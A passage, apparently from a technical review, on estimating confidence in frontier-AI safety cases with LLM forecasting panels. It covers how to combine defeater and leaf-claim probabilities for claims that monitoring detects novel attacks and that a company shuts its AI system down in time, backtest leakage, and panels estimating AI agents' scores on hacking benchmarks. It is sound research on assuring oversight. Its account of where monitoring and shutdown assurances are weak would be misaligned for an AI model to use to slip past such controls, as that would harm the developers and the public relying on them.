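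Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for components that require a judgement about the future. They suggest that building a probability into the claim might help. For instance, a developer could claim that monitoring catches at least nine in ten novel attacks within a day, but would then have to show that the harm from the missed attacks was acceptable.

### Multiplying the eight defeaters

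Barrett and colleagues did not combine their panel's estimates for the eight defeaters in the cyber template. If the defeaters were independent, the probability that none of them holds would be

0.27 × 0.29 × 0.31 × 0.32 × 0.33 × 0.34 × 0.38 × 0.81 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. This looks like a devastating verdict on the safety case, but there are good reasons not to believe it.

The defeaters are unlikely to be independent, since five of the eight concern the tests of the model's capabilities. A competent evaluation team would make several of these less likely at once, and a careless one would make them all more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team is good, and that each of seven defeaters has a 10% chance of holding if the team is good and a 93% chance if it is poor. Each defeater then has a probability of about 68% overall, but the chance that none holds is about 14%, over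 400 times what it would be if they were independent. Given the panel's estimates for the eight defeaters, the chance that none holds could be anywhere from 0 to 27%.

The number also would not measure confidence in the top claim. If investigators found that attackers have better training data than evaluators, the claim about the model's abilities would lose its support, but the model might still be harmless. The estimates also describe an unfinished template, and an assessor following Assurance 2.0 would calculate overall confidence only after developers had dealt with the doubts.

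An assessor who multiplied the result for the fragment by the 0.03% would count some doubts twice. If she has lowered the probability of the detection claim to 60% because attacks often go unnoticed, that number already includes part of the doubt that attacks may outpace monitoring.

### Claims that succeed or fail together

The leaf claims of the fragment aren't independent either. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff, budget and research may serve monitoring, revision and shutdown. A company that neglects one may neglect them all, in which case the true joint probability is higher than the product. If all seven components always failed together, 95% for each would be enough for 95% overall. If the developer can't show that the failures overlap, it needs 99.3% for each.

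When claims follow one another in time, an assessor can multiply conditional probabilities:

P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(shutdown, given both)

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the fragment this way in their 2025 report. They argue that the leaf claims already have this conditional form, because the five days for revision start at detection and the last day starts when the safety claim fails. The product is then exact without assuming independence. They get 21.8%, while Barrett and colleagues get 17.4% before rounding. The results differ only because Bloomfield and Rushby leave out the side-claim about delays.

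The calculation is exact only if the panellists estimated those conditional probabilities. A panellist who is asked whether staff will revise the safety case within five days of detection may give an estimate for an average novel attack. But attacks that monitoring catches within a day may be simpler than average and need a simpler revision. A safer question would begin, "Suppose that monitoring has flagged a novel attack within one day of its start."

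Other arguments call for a different formula altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three claims with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the parent claim | Result |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown (sum of doubts) | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent (product) | 61% |
| All are needed, and earlier successes make later ones likelier | 76% |
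| Each covers a separate and equal share of the possible problems (average) | 85% |
| The problems one claim rules out include all those the others rule out (highest value) | 90% |
| Each rules out problems independently of the others (product of doubts) | 99.7% |

The third row uses assumed probabilities of 89% for the second claim given the first and 95% for the third given both. With the same three estimates, the choice of formula changes the result by up to 45 percentage points. An LLM panel that supplies only probabilities doesn't help with this choice, so an analyst has to base it on the content of the argument.

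The last row covers redundant lines of argument, where a second line can cover what the first misses. Barrett and colleagues suggest two sources for monitoring, which are automated analysis of chat groups on the dark web and intelligence shared by companies' security centres. If each source alone has a 60% chance of catching every novel attack, the chance that at least one does so is 84% (1 − 0.4²) when they fail independently and 60% when they always fail together. An attacker who works alone and leaves few traces could escape both, so the true value probably lies in between. Even 84% would raise the result for the fragment only from 0.17 to 0.24, because the other six components are unchanged.

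Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubts about redundancy by adding a side-claim that the lines of evidence are different enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the side-claim, the result falls to 89.5%, lower than for testing alone. That is too pessimistic if the only doubt is whether the methods share blind spots, because the evidence from testing would still be valid.

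### The penalty on detailed cases

Whether the probabilities are multiplied or the doubts are added up, each added claim that is in any doubt lowers the overall figure. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough safety case will therefore tend to score worse. In the reworked fragment, leaving out the side-claim about delays raised the result from 17% to 22%, although a weekend's delay was no less likely.

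Suppose a panel gives the shutdown claim a probability of 80%. An analyst then splits it into three claims: the warning reaches the executives in time, they decide to shut the system down, and engineers carry out the decision. If the panel gives each claim 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, the product is 73%. The estimate has fallen by 7 points, although nobody has learned anything bad about the company.

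Probability theory doesn't require this loss. If the three estimates were consistent with the first one, they would multiply to 80%, for example at about 93% each. The loss occurs because panellists don't raise their estimates enough when a claim becomes narrower. Asking them to estimate both the whole claim and its parts would expose the mismatch, but wouldn't show which answer was right.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise a calculated value by hand when a case takes smaller and better justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. A developer close to its target would also have a reason to raise the value more than the case justifies.

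### What a Bayesian network asks of a panel

A Bayesian network represents dependence directly, in a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those that depend on it and a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity. Bloomfield and Rushby use one to model a software test in which engineers derive both the program and the standard for judging its output from the same specification. An error in the specification can then cause a fault in the program and also prevent the test from detecting it.

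In a simple network for the seven-day claim, the one common cause could be whether the safety team has enough money and authority. The figures below are invented, but their overall values match the three leaf probabilities in the fragment.

| | Strong team (70% likely) | Weak team (30% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Revision within 5 days | 96% | 76% | 90% |
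| Shutdown within 1 day | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| All three | 68% | 9% | 50% |

The product of the overall values was 43%, so the common cause adds 7 points. In the network, evidence about one claim also changes the probability of others. If the assessor learned for certain that the company would shut the system down in time, the probability of a strong team would rise from 70% to 83%, and that of the detection claim would rise from 60% to about 67%, whereas the product rule would leave it at 60%.

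The panel now has to estimate seven probabilities instead of three: the probability that the team is strong, and the probability of each of the three leaf claims with a strong team and with a weak one. A claim that depends on k yes-or-no conditions needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so one with three conditions needs eight. Analysts can reduce this number with shortcuts such as the "noisy-OR", which needs only one probability per cause, plus one for the case where no cause is present. However, the noisy-OR assumes that each cause acts separately, which is again an assumption of independence, though a more limited one.

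The extra questions are also harder. Even a panellist who thinks the safety team is strong must estimate the chance of a shutdown if the team were weak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian networks as good at taking in new evidence from benchmarks, attack exercises and incidents, but lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated values from experts as one limitation. The paper is about risk models, but a panel for a safety case would face the same kind of question.

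The panel's conditional answers can be checked against its direct estimate for the claim. Their average, weighted by the probability of each kind of team, should equal that estimate. For shutdown, the figures in the table give 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. If the panel had answered 95% when asked directly, at least one of its answers would be wrong.

Someone also has to draw the network's arrows, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a creative act because the safety argument doesn't show which claims share a cause. They recommend networks only for the parts of an argument where the dependence is complex, and they say the numbers in their own example were "plucked from the air". They value networks mainly because analysts can change one number and see how much the others change.

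### The dispute over quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, made the best-known case against such calculations. Working at NASA, they examined twelve methods, five of which used Bayesian networks. Most proposals offered an example with a plausible result but no controlled experiment or historical study. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then looked for similar cases with implausible results, and found at least one for nine of the twelve methods. They concluded that quantitative methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should go into service.

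Graydon and Holloway give the example of a system that is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. Confidence in the system's safety should depend heavily on confidence that the list is complete. But when they cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01%, one method lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another example, averaging 19 strong claims with one very weak claim hides the weak one.

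Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach avoids both failures. Their formula multiplies by confidence in the completeness of the list, so confidence in safety would fall to about 0.009%. Their averaging formula would still hide one weak claim among twenty, but they say the logical assessment would already have rejected the case, since nobody could judge such a claim true. This reply is weaker for claims such as the one about shutdown, because the logical assessment would depend on the same disputed evidence that a panel would use to estimate the claim's probability. Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with worked examples of their own.

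In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend general use of the two rules that Barrett and colleagues applied, because the results are always very low at the top of a large argument and depend little on its structure. They still accept the product for a chain of events like the seven-day claim, and they accept both rules as a warning that some part of an argument needs another look. They still value numbers mainly for comparing arguments and their parts, but also for deciding how much assurance work a less critical system needs.

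Comparisons of this kind need less accuracy. If a panel overstates every component by 5 percentage points, the overall figure is badly wrong, but the components stay in the right order. Under the product rule, the developer raises the overall probability most by removing all doubt from the component with the lowest probability, and the order is enough to identify that component. Random errors can change the order. In the fragment, detection has a probability of 0.6 and the next lowest component has 0.7, so errors of a few percentage points would still leave detection lowest but could easily reorder the four components between 0.7 and 0.8.

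Barrett and colleagues turned this idea into a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. They add the probability that the defeater holds to the gain in overall confidence if it is refuted, then divide by the effort of investigating it. All the inputs in their example are hypothetical. Refuting the doubt about detection raises overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about shutdown raises it to only 0.20. With estimated efforts of 0.6 and 0.8, the doubts score 1.38 and 0.85, so detection comes first.

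With equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects this score, because it is at most about a tenth as large as the probability. The panel's estimates would not affect it much either, because seven of the eight fall between 62% and 73%. A defeater at 62% that takes an effort of 0.6 would rank ahead of one at 73% that takes 0.8, unless refuting the second raised overall confidence by at least 10 points more than refuting the first. The order of these seven defeaters would therefore depend mostly on the safety team's own guesses about effort. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how far the ranking depends on the weights.

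## Tests against known answers

Barrett and colleagues tested their pipeline on ordinary forecasting questions before using it on the defeaters in the cyber template. Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels against AI systems' known scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither test involved a safety case, so the results apply to safety cases only to the extent that the test questions resemble the ones a safety case raises.

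### One hundred Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events and receive scores for accuracy. Barrett and colleagues took 100 yes-or-no questions that appeared there after 1 December 2023 and whose answers had since become known. GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ends in October 2023, so the panel had to forecast the answers rather than remember them. The panellists saw a description of each question but couldn't search for news. Barrett and colleagues compared the panel's result with the Metaculus users' average forecast when each question closed.

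The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus users and had a better calibration score. Barrett and colleagues take this as preliminary grounds for using the panel on defeaters. But they don't define the calibration score or report a Brier score, so it's unclear whether the panel or the Metaculus users forecast better.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the humans, who could have more than six months of news that the model lacked. Whether a parliament will pass a bill by June is much easier to forecast in late May than in the previous October. Better-informed forecasters should give more extreme probabilities, so the panel's moderate ones may only reflect its missing information. They suggest a fairer test that uses human forecasts made when the model's training data ended.

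The panel and the crowd disagreed most on political and organisational questions whose answers depended on changing alliances or strategic decisions. The shutdown claim in the safety case is a question of this kind.

### Calibration in a conclave

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a papal election to show that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. One of 100 cardinals will become pope, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 1% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. He is less well calibrated, because one in five of his 10% estimates comes true and none of his 0.5% estimates do. His expected calibration error is about 0.010 and hers is 0, but his Brier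 score is better, at 0.0085 against her 0.0099.

The Arcadia Impact panel may have forecast well, or it may have stayed close to the overall rate of "yes" answers, like the forecaster who gave every cardinal the same chance. Either could produce moderate probabilities and a better calibration score.

A hundred questions are also too few to measure calibration precisely. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates were spread evenly over the scale and sorted into ten groups of ten, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the estimates and the outcomes. For example, if ten events each have a 45% chance of happening, often three or six of them will happen. A difference of a few points between two forecasters could therefore easily be luck.

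### Disagreement as a warning sign

Barrett and colleagues also found that panellists disagreed more on the questions the panel got wrong than on those it got right. They presumably counted a forecast as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares how two groups rank, gave p = 0.053, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about one such test in 19 if disagreement had nothing to do with error. Barrett and colleagues call this a strong tendency, although the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and say it needs further investigation.

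Even a firm link between disagreement and error might not be useful, because disagreement might add no information beyond the panel's average. A well-calibrated panel is wrong about half the time when its average is close to 50%, and its answers have room to spread in both directions. When its average is 3%, it is rarely wrong, and most of its answers are close to zero. An analyst could test whether disagreement still goes with error among questions on which the panel gave similar averages.

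### How backtests flatter forecasters

The Arcadia Impact test was a backtest, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but that it should know nothing about. Backtests are popular because nobody has to wait for the answers. Much of the early optimism about forecasting with language models came from 2024 papers that compared models with human crowds. Halawi and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, let GPT-4 look up news and used more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions from five platforms. Its Brier score was close to the human crowd's, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, combined the forecasts of twelve models, a more varied group than 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini. The combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from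 those of a crowd of 925 people, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Paleka and colleagues found several ways a backtest can reveal its answers. For example, someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be known. Halawi and colleagues' dataset included a question about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could have resolved during their test period, which ended in January 2024, only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way.

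Barrett and colleagues also chose questions that had already resolved. A question with a deadline in 2030 could have entered their set only if the event had happened early or become impossible. This selection would make the set unlike the questions that people ask before they know the answer, even if the panellists never noticed it.

Some researchers write backtest questions from old news stories, which creates a different bias because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. On one such dataset, simple classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

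Search makes the problem much worse. *ForecastGym* (2026) compares forecasts on 60 settled questions, made either with search results saved before the outcome or with results gathered afterwards and filtered by date. Forecasts made with the saved results had a Brier score of 0.224. The score improved to 0.137 with later results from the search provider Tavily and to 0.080 with those from Exa, because the filtered results still revealed the answer in 60% of cases with Tavily and 92% with Exa. The Arcadia Impact panel avoided this problem because it couldn't search, but a developer would face it if they tested a panel on past security incidents and let it look up documents.

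A model's official cutoff date is not fully reliable either. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the first question. Barrett and colleagues left a gap of about a month after the end of October, though the answer to each question came later still.

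### A little leakage goes a long way

A model doesn't have to remember an answer exactly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest one and the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P(honest) + w × Y

Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the weight of the leaked information. The leak multiplies the forecast's distance from Y by 1 − w, so it multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². This lowers the model's Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w) of what it would have been without the leak.

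For example, suppose a model without leakage would have given 60% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which removes three-quarters of the error. Leakage also helps most on surprising outcomes, where a forecast without it would have been far off, and these are the questions where a safety assessor would most like to see a good record.

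Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't work as a check for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the earlier questions. Training gives models more information about the months just before their cutoff than about anything later. This legitimate information becomes less useful for later questions, so scores fall in a way that looks like leakage.

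A backtest's score alone doesn't show whether leakage affected it, so measuring leakage requires evidence from outside the backtest. Without leakage, a model's knowledge should fade gradually, so an analyst can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. An analyst can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. When Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff but no significant leakage in five models that the simple check would have flagged.

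Asking a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for real ignorance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses and about 80 other sources, cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend ignorance differed by 52% from those of models that were really ignorant. The review also describes a 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting by Phan and colleagues, based on a backtest of 177 Metaculus questions. Their system scored 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Halawi could not reproduce the result in an informal check on other questions.

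### Forecasting by language models in 2026

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts of future events and score them once the outcomes are known. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only unresolved questions. In its first results, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, clearly beat every language model. Their Brier score was 0.096, against 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best models.

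The gap has since narrowed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines several models. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

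Tournament results have changed in the same direction. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of its top human forecasters in four quarterly tournaments. The humans led in all four, three times by a statistically significant margin. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Cup rankings depend partly on how many questions an entrant answers. In the spring 2026 Cup, a fairly simple bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

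The claim of parity also has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that steadily improving models are being compared with a fixed human score. The Institute acknowledges the problem and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

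Forecasters on ForecastBench can also see a market price for each market question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied these prices, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculates how well a forecaster would do by copying the price every time. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

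For a safety case, the most important comparison in this analysis is between models run with and without the market price. On the benchmark's index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. No market sets a price on whether a company will shut down its AI system within a day, so a panel would have to estimate that probability without one.

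A panel would, however, have the evidence in the safety case, and evidence makes a large difference to accuracy. In *ForecastGym*, where lower scores are better, five recent models scored between 0.208 and 0.244 with search results and between 0.258 and 0.300 without them. The market scored 0.176, and answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

The Arcadia Impact panel forecast without search results and used a small model that was already less capable than the best models of its time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the first four Metaculus bot tournaments, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used one of the most capable models available. Barrett and colleagues' result may therefore understate what a current panel could do. But the good results of 2026 came from systems that used extensive search and several different models, so a developer can't cite them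 as evidence that 50 copies of one model, working only from a prompt, would forecast as well.

### Questions about chess and questions about shutdowns

Forecasting benchmarks also cover very different subjects from safety cases. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticises them for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,353 come under security and defence. Few of these are probably relevant to cyber risk, because 3,220 come from a database of armed conflicts and follow a few fixed templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase. A good score on questions like these shows that a system can extend a series of numbers, which helps little with a decision that a company has never had to take.

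Another difference is that safety cases often need conditional probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. Experts expected gradual improvement but had no recent measurements.

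This weakness affects some components more than others. If the company has already passed its shutdown drill, P(C|E) is an ordinary forecast by somebody who knows about the drill. But a Bayesian network also requires estimates for difficult conditional questions, such as how likely a shutdown would be if the safety team were weak.

### Hidden scores on three cyber benchmarks

Lorenz and Fritz chose known answers that are closer to cyber risk. They used the success rates of AI agents, language models equipped with tools for acting on a computer, on three benchmarks:

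- BountyBench tests whether agents can detect, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in 25 real systems. It has ten agents and three types of task, which gives 30 success rates.
- Cybench has 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions and results for 20 agents.
- CyberGym asks agents to write code that triggers one of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. It has results for 23 agents.

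The researchers hid one success rate at a time and gave the panel all the others, along with descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. Five personas each estimated the hidden rate, and the panel's answer was the mean of their estimates.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, correlation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1, mean error (points) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
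| Claude Opus 4.1, mean error (points) | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, correlation | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, mean error (points) | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Mean of the other agents, error (points) | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

A correlation of 1 means that the estimates and true values lie on a rising straight line. A panel that was always 20 points too high could still reach 1, so the mean error matters as well. On both measures, the two leading models did far better than a simple average of the other agents' scores. The openly available models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as the leading two.

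Llama-4 Maverick was the only one of the five models that did not reason at length before answering. Its error was close to the others' on BountyBench but about twice theirs on Cybench. A developer who had tested a Llama panel only on BountyBench would have had no warning of the larger error on Cybench, even though both benchmarks are about hacking.

These tests used a single round, in which no mediator summarised the answers and no panellist saw another's estimate. The results therefore apply only to the average of five separate answers. They don't show whether a Delphi study's feedback would have improved that average or made it worse, as feedback did for the average ransom in the ransomware study.

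The correlation on BountyBench also overstates the panels' skill. Agents detected between 0% and 12.5% of the vulnerabilities but patched between 25% and 90%, so anyone who knows that detection is much harder than patching will get a high correlation over all 30 numbers. Just predicting the average for each type of task gives 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71, so they could also tell stronger agents from weaker ones, but less reliably than the overall correlation suggests.

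### Taking the evidence away

If a panel uses the evidence it is given, it should do worse when that evidence is removed. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test without the agents' names, without the benchmark description, and without either. With both removed, the panel saw only numbers, and the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it was 0.97 and 0.92. Nearly all of the improvement came from the agents' names and descriptions, and the benchmark description made hardly any difference.

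Averaging can explain the negative correlations, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the scores that remain. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and somebody guesses each hidden score by averaging the other two. The guesses are 40%, 35% and 15%, so the best agent gets the lowest guess. A panel that knows only the other scores and guesses near their middle will tend to make the same mistake, so its guesses should correlate negatively with the true scores.

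The panellists' explanations show how they used the names. One panellist, estimating the score of an agent based on GPT-4o, reasoned that it should be weaker than an agent that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%, and settled on about 30%. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names, the same panellist looked for a gap in the list of scores and chose a number that fell within it.

This is interpolation, which means estimating an unknown value from known values on either side. It requires some knowledge of how capable the agents are, which the panels evidently had. On CyberGym, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see, so the panellists had to estimate beyond the known range. The defeaters about novel attacks are more like this case. A harder test would hide the five best agents at once and ask the panel to estimate their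 performance from the rest.

### Memory of published results

The panels might have remembered the scores instead of working them out. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after the stated training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but an early version of Cybench appeared before them. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked both models for each agent's Cybench score without showing them any other results. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gives an error of 20 points, only slightly worse than GPT-5.1's.

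They also looked at agents whose Cybench results came out after each model's cutoff. The error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1, on 11 agents, and from 4.9 to 6.7 points for Opus 4.1, on eight. Both increases could be due to chance. This check has too few agents to detect a modest effect of memory, but together with the recall test it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the accuracy. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so release dates can't rule out memory for them.

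### Calibrated averages and narrow ranges

Lorenz and Fritz measured calibration by treating each estimated success rate as the probability that the agent would solve any given task. The expected calibration errors of the two leading models were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The researchers also calculated the error that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated panel. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each score is based on only 40 tasks, none of the five models had a larger error than chance could explain. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, chance could explain at most about 0.6 points, but all five models had errors between 2.1 and 4.5 points. The panels were therefore slightly miscalibrated, but the two smaller benchmarks had too few tasks to show it.

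The Brier score of the two leading models, pooled over all three benchmarks, was about 0.129. Predicting the overall success rate for every agent would have scored 0.163. Telling agents apart improved the panels' score by 0.040, and miscalibration worsened it by 0.006. This is evidence of resolution, which the Metaculus test did not provide, although about 95% of the data come from CyberGym.

The panellists' uncertainty ranges were much less reliable. Each panellist gave a plausible range as well as an estimate, and the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated intervals. This matters for a safety case because a cautious assessor might use the lower end of each range instead of the best guess. Even if each range had an 80% chance of containing the true value and the misses were independent,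 the chance that all seven ranges in the fragment about novel attacks contained their true values would be only about 21% (0.8⁷).

An average error of about 5 points would also be too large for that fragment, which needs 99.3% for each component to reach 95% overall. The benchmark errors went in both directions and came from success rates across the scale, so they might be smaller near 100%. But hardly any of the scores were that high, so the tests are little guide to a panel's accuracy there.

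### Latent quantities and rare events

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known answers as a necessary condition for using a panel, but a panel that meets it might still be wrong about quantities that nobody can observe. When estimating a benchmark score, a panel can draw on the scores of similar agents on the same tasks. For the probability that executives would shut down a profitable system, it has at most distant comparisons, such as product recalls in other industries. This is one reason Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts.

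Statisticians can test some estimates of latent quantities by checking whether they help to predict data. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, in *AutoElicit* (2025), asked language models for prior distributions over the coefficients of simple predictive models, including one that detects urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensor recordings. Nobody can observe a coefficient directly, but a model that starts from a good prior should need fewer examples to make accurate predictions. The priors from language models reduced errors substantially compared with uninformative ones. Selby and colleagues, in *Had Enough of Experts?* (2024), also explored using language models to provide priors, and had them fill in missing data.

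Such tests show that a language model can supply useful quantitative information about something unobservable. A poor prior does little harm in them, because new data soon correct it. A panel's first estimate of the probability for the shutdown claim, however, would stay in the safety case uncorrected if no real attack ever tested it.

The usual scores also hardly reward skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has modest skill on the toss-ups scores about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower scores are better. Choosing a forecaster for a safety case by this ranking would therefore select the one who is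 worse at predicting rare events.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score and calibration. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors near 0% and 100%. Suppose one forecaster says 59% when the true chance is 50%, and another says 99% when it is 90%. Both are 9 points too high, and on average both lose the same amount on the Brier score compared with stating the true chance. On the logarithmic score, the second loses almost nine times as much as the first. A test of panels for safety cases should therefore report the logarithmic score, provided that the recorded answers are reliable, since a single wrongly recorded answer can also greatly worsen a confident forecaster's score.

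Success in tournaments can even depend on avoiding extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the winning bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament capped their bots' forecasts at a minimum and a maximum. These winners tended to score higher than the others. Capping makes sense in a tournament because one confident mistake can cancel a season's gains. But if a developer used a bot with a cap of 97% for its safety case, the product of the seven components' probabilities could never exceed about 81%, however strong the evidence was.

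## Comparisons with human expert panels

The probability that a company would shut down its AI system on time has no known value to check against, but an LLM panel's estimate can be compared with one from human experts. Researchers have made such comparisons for malware, ransomware and melting ice sheets, but not yet for a safety case. The value of a close match depends on how accurate the human panels are.

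### The record of human Delphi panels

Rowe and Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi with other ways of combining people's judgments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat the simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that met and talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 80 times, but one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur more than once in five. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

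A count of wins doesn't show how large the errors were. A Delphi group could beat a plain average in every study and still be too inaccurate for a safety case. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the conditions under which the groups had worked. This makes it hard to tell when the method works and which part of it helps.

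The record also applies only to panels that receive feedback. An LLM panel that answers once, like the one in the SaferAI study, is what the review calls a statistical group, so the 12 wins, if they are relevant at all, are evidence against it.

The 1975 book *Delphi Critique* claims there is considerable evidence that the answers of laypeople and experts are indistinguishable in most cases. If that is true of cyber risk, an LLM panel that matches the experts may have done no better than a group of laypeople would. The malware, ransomware and ice-sheet studies had no lay panels, so they can't rule this out.

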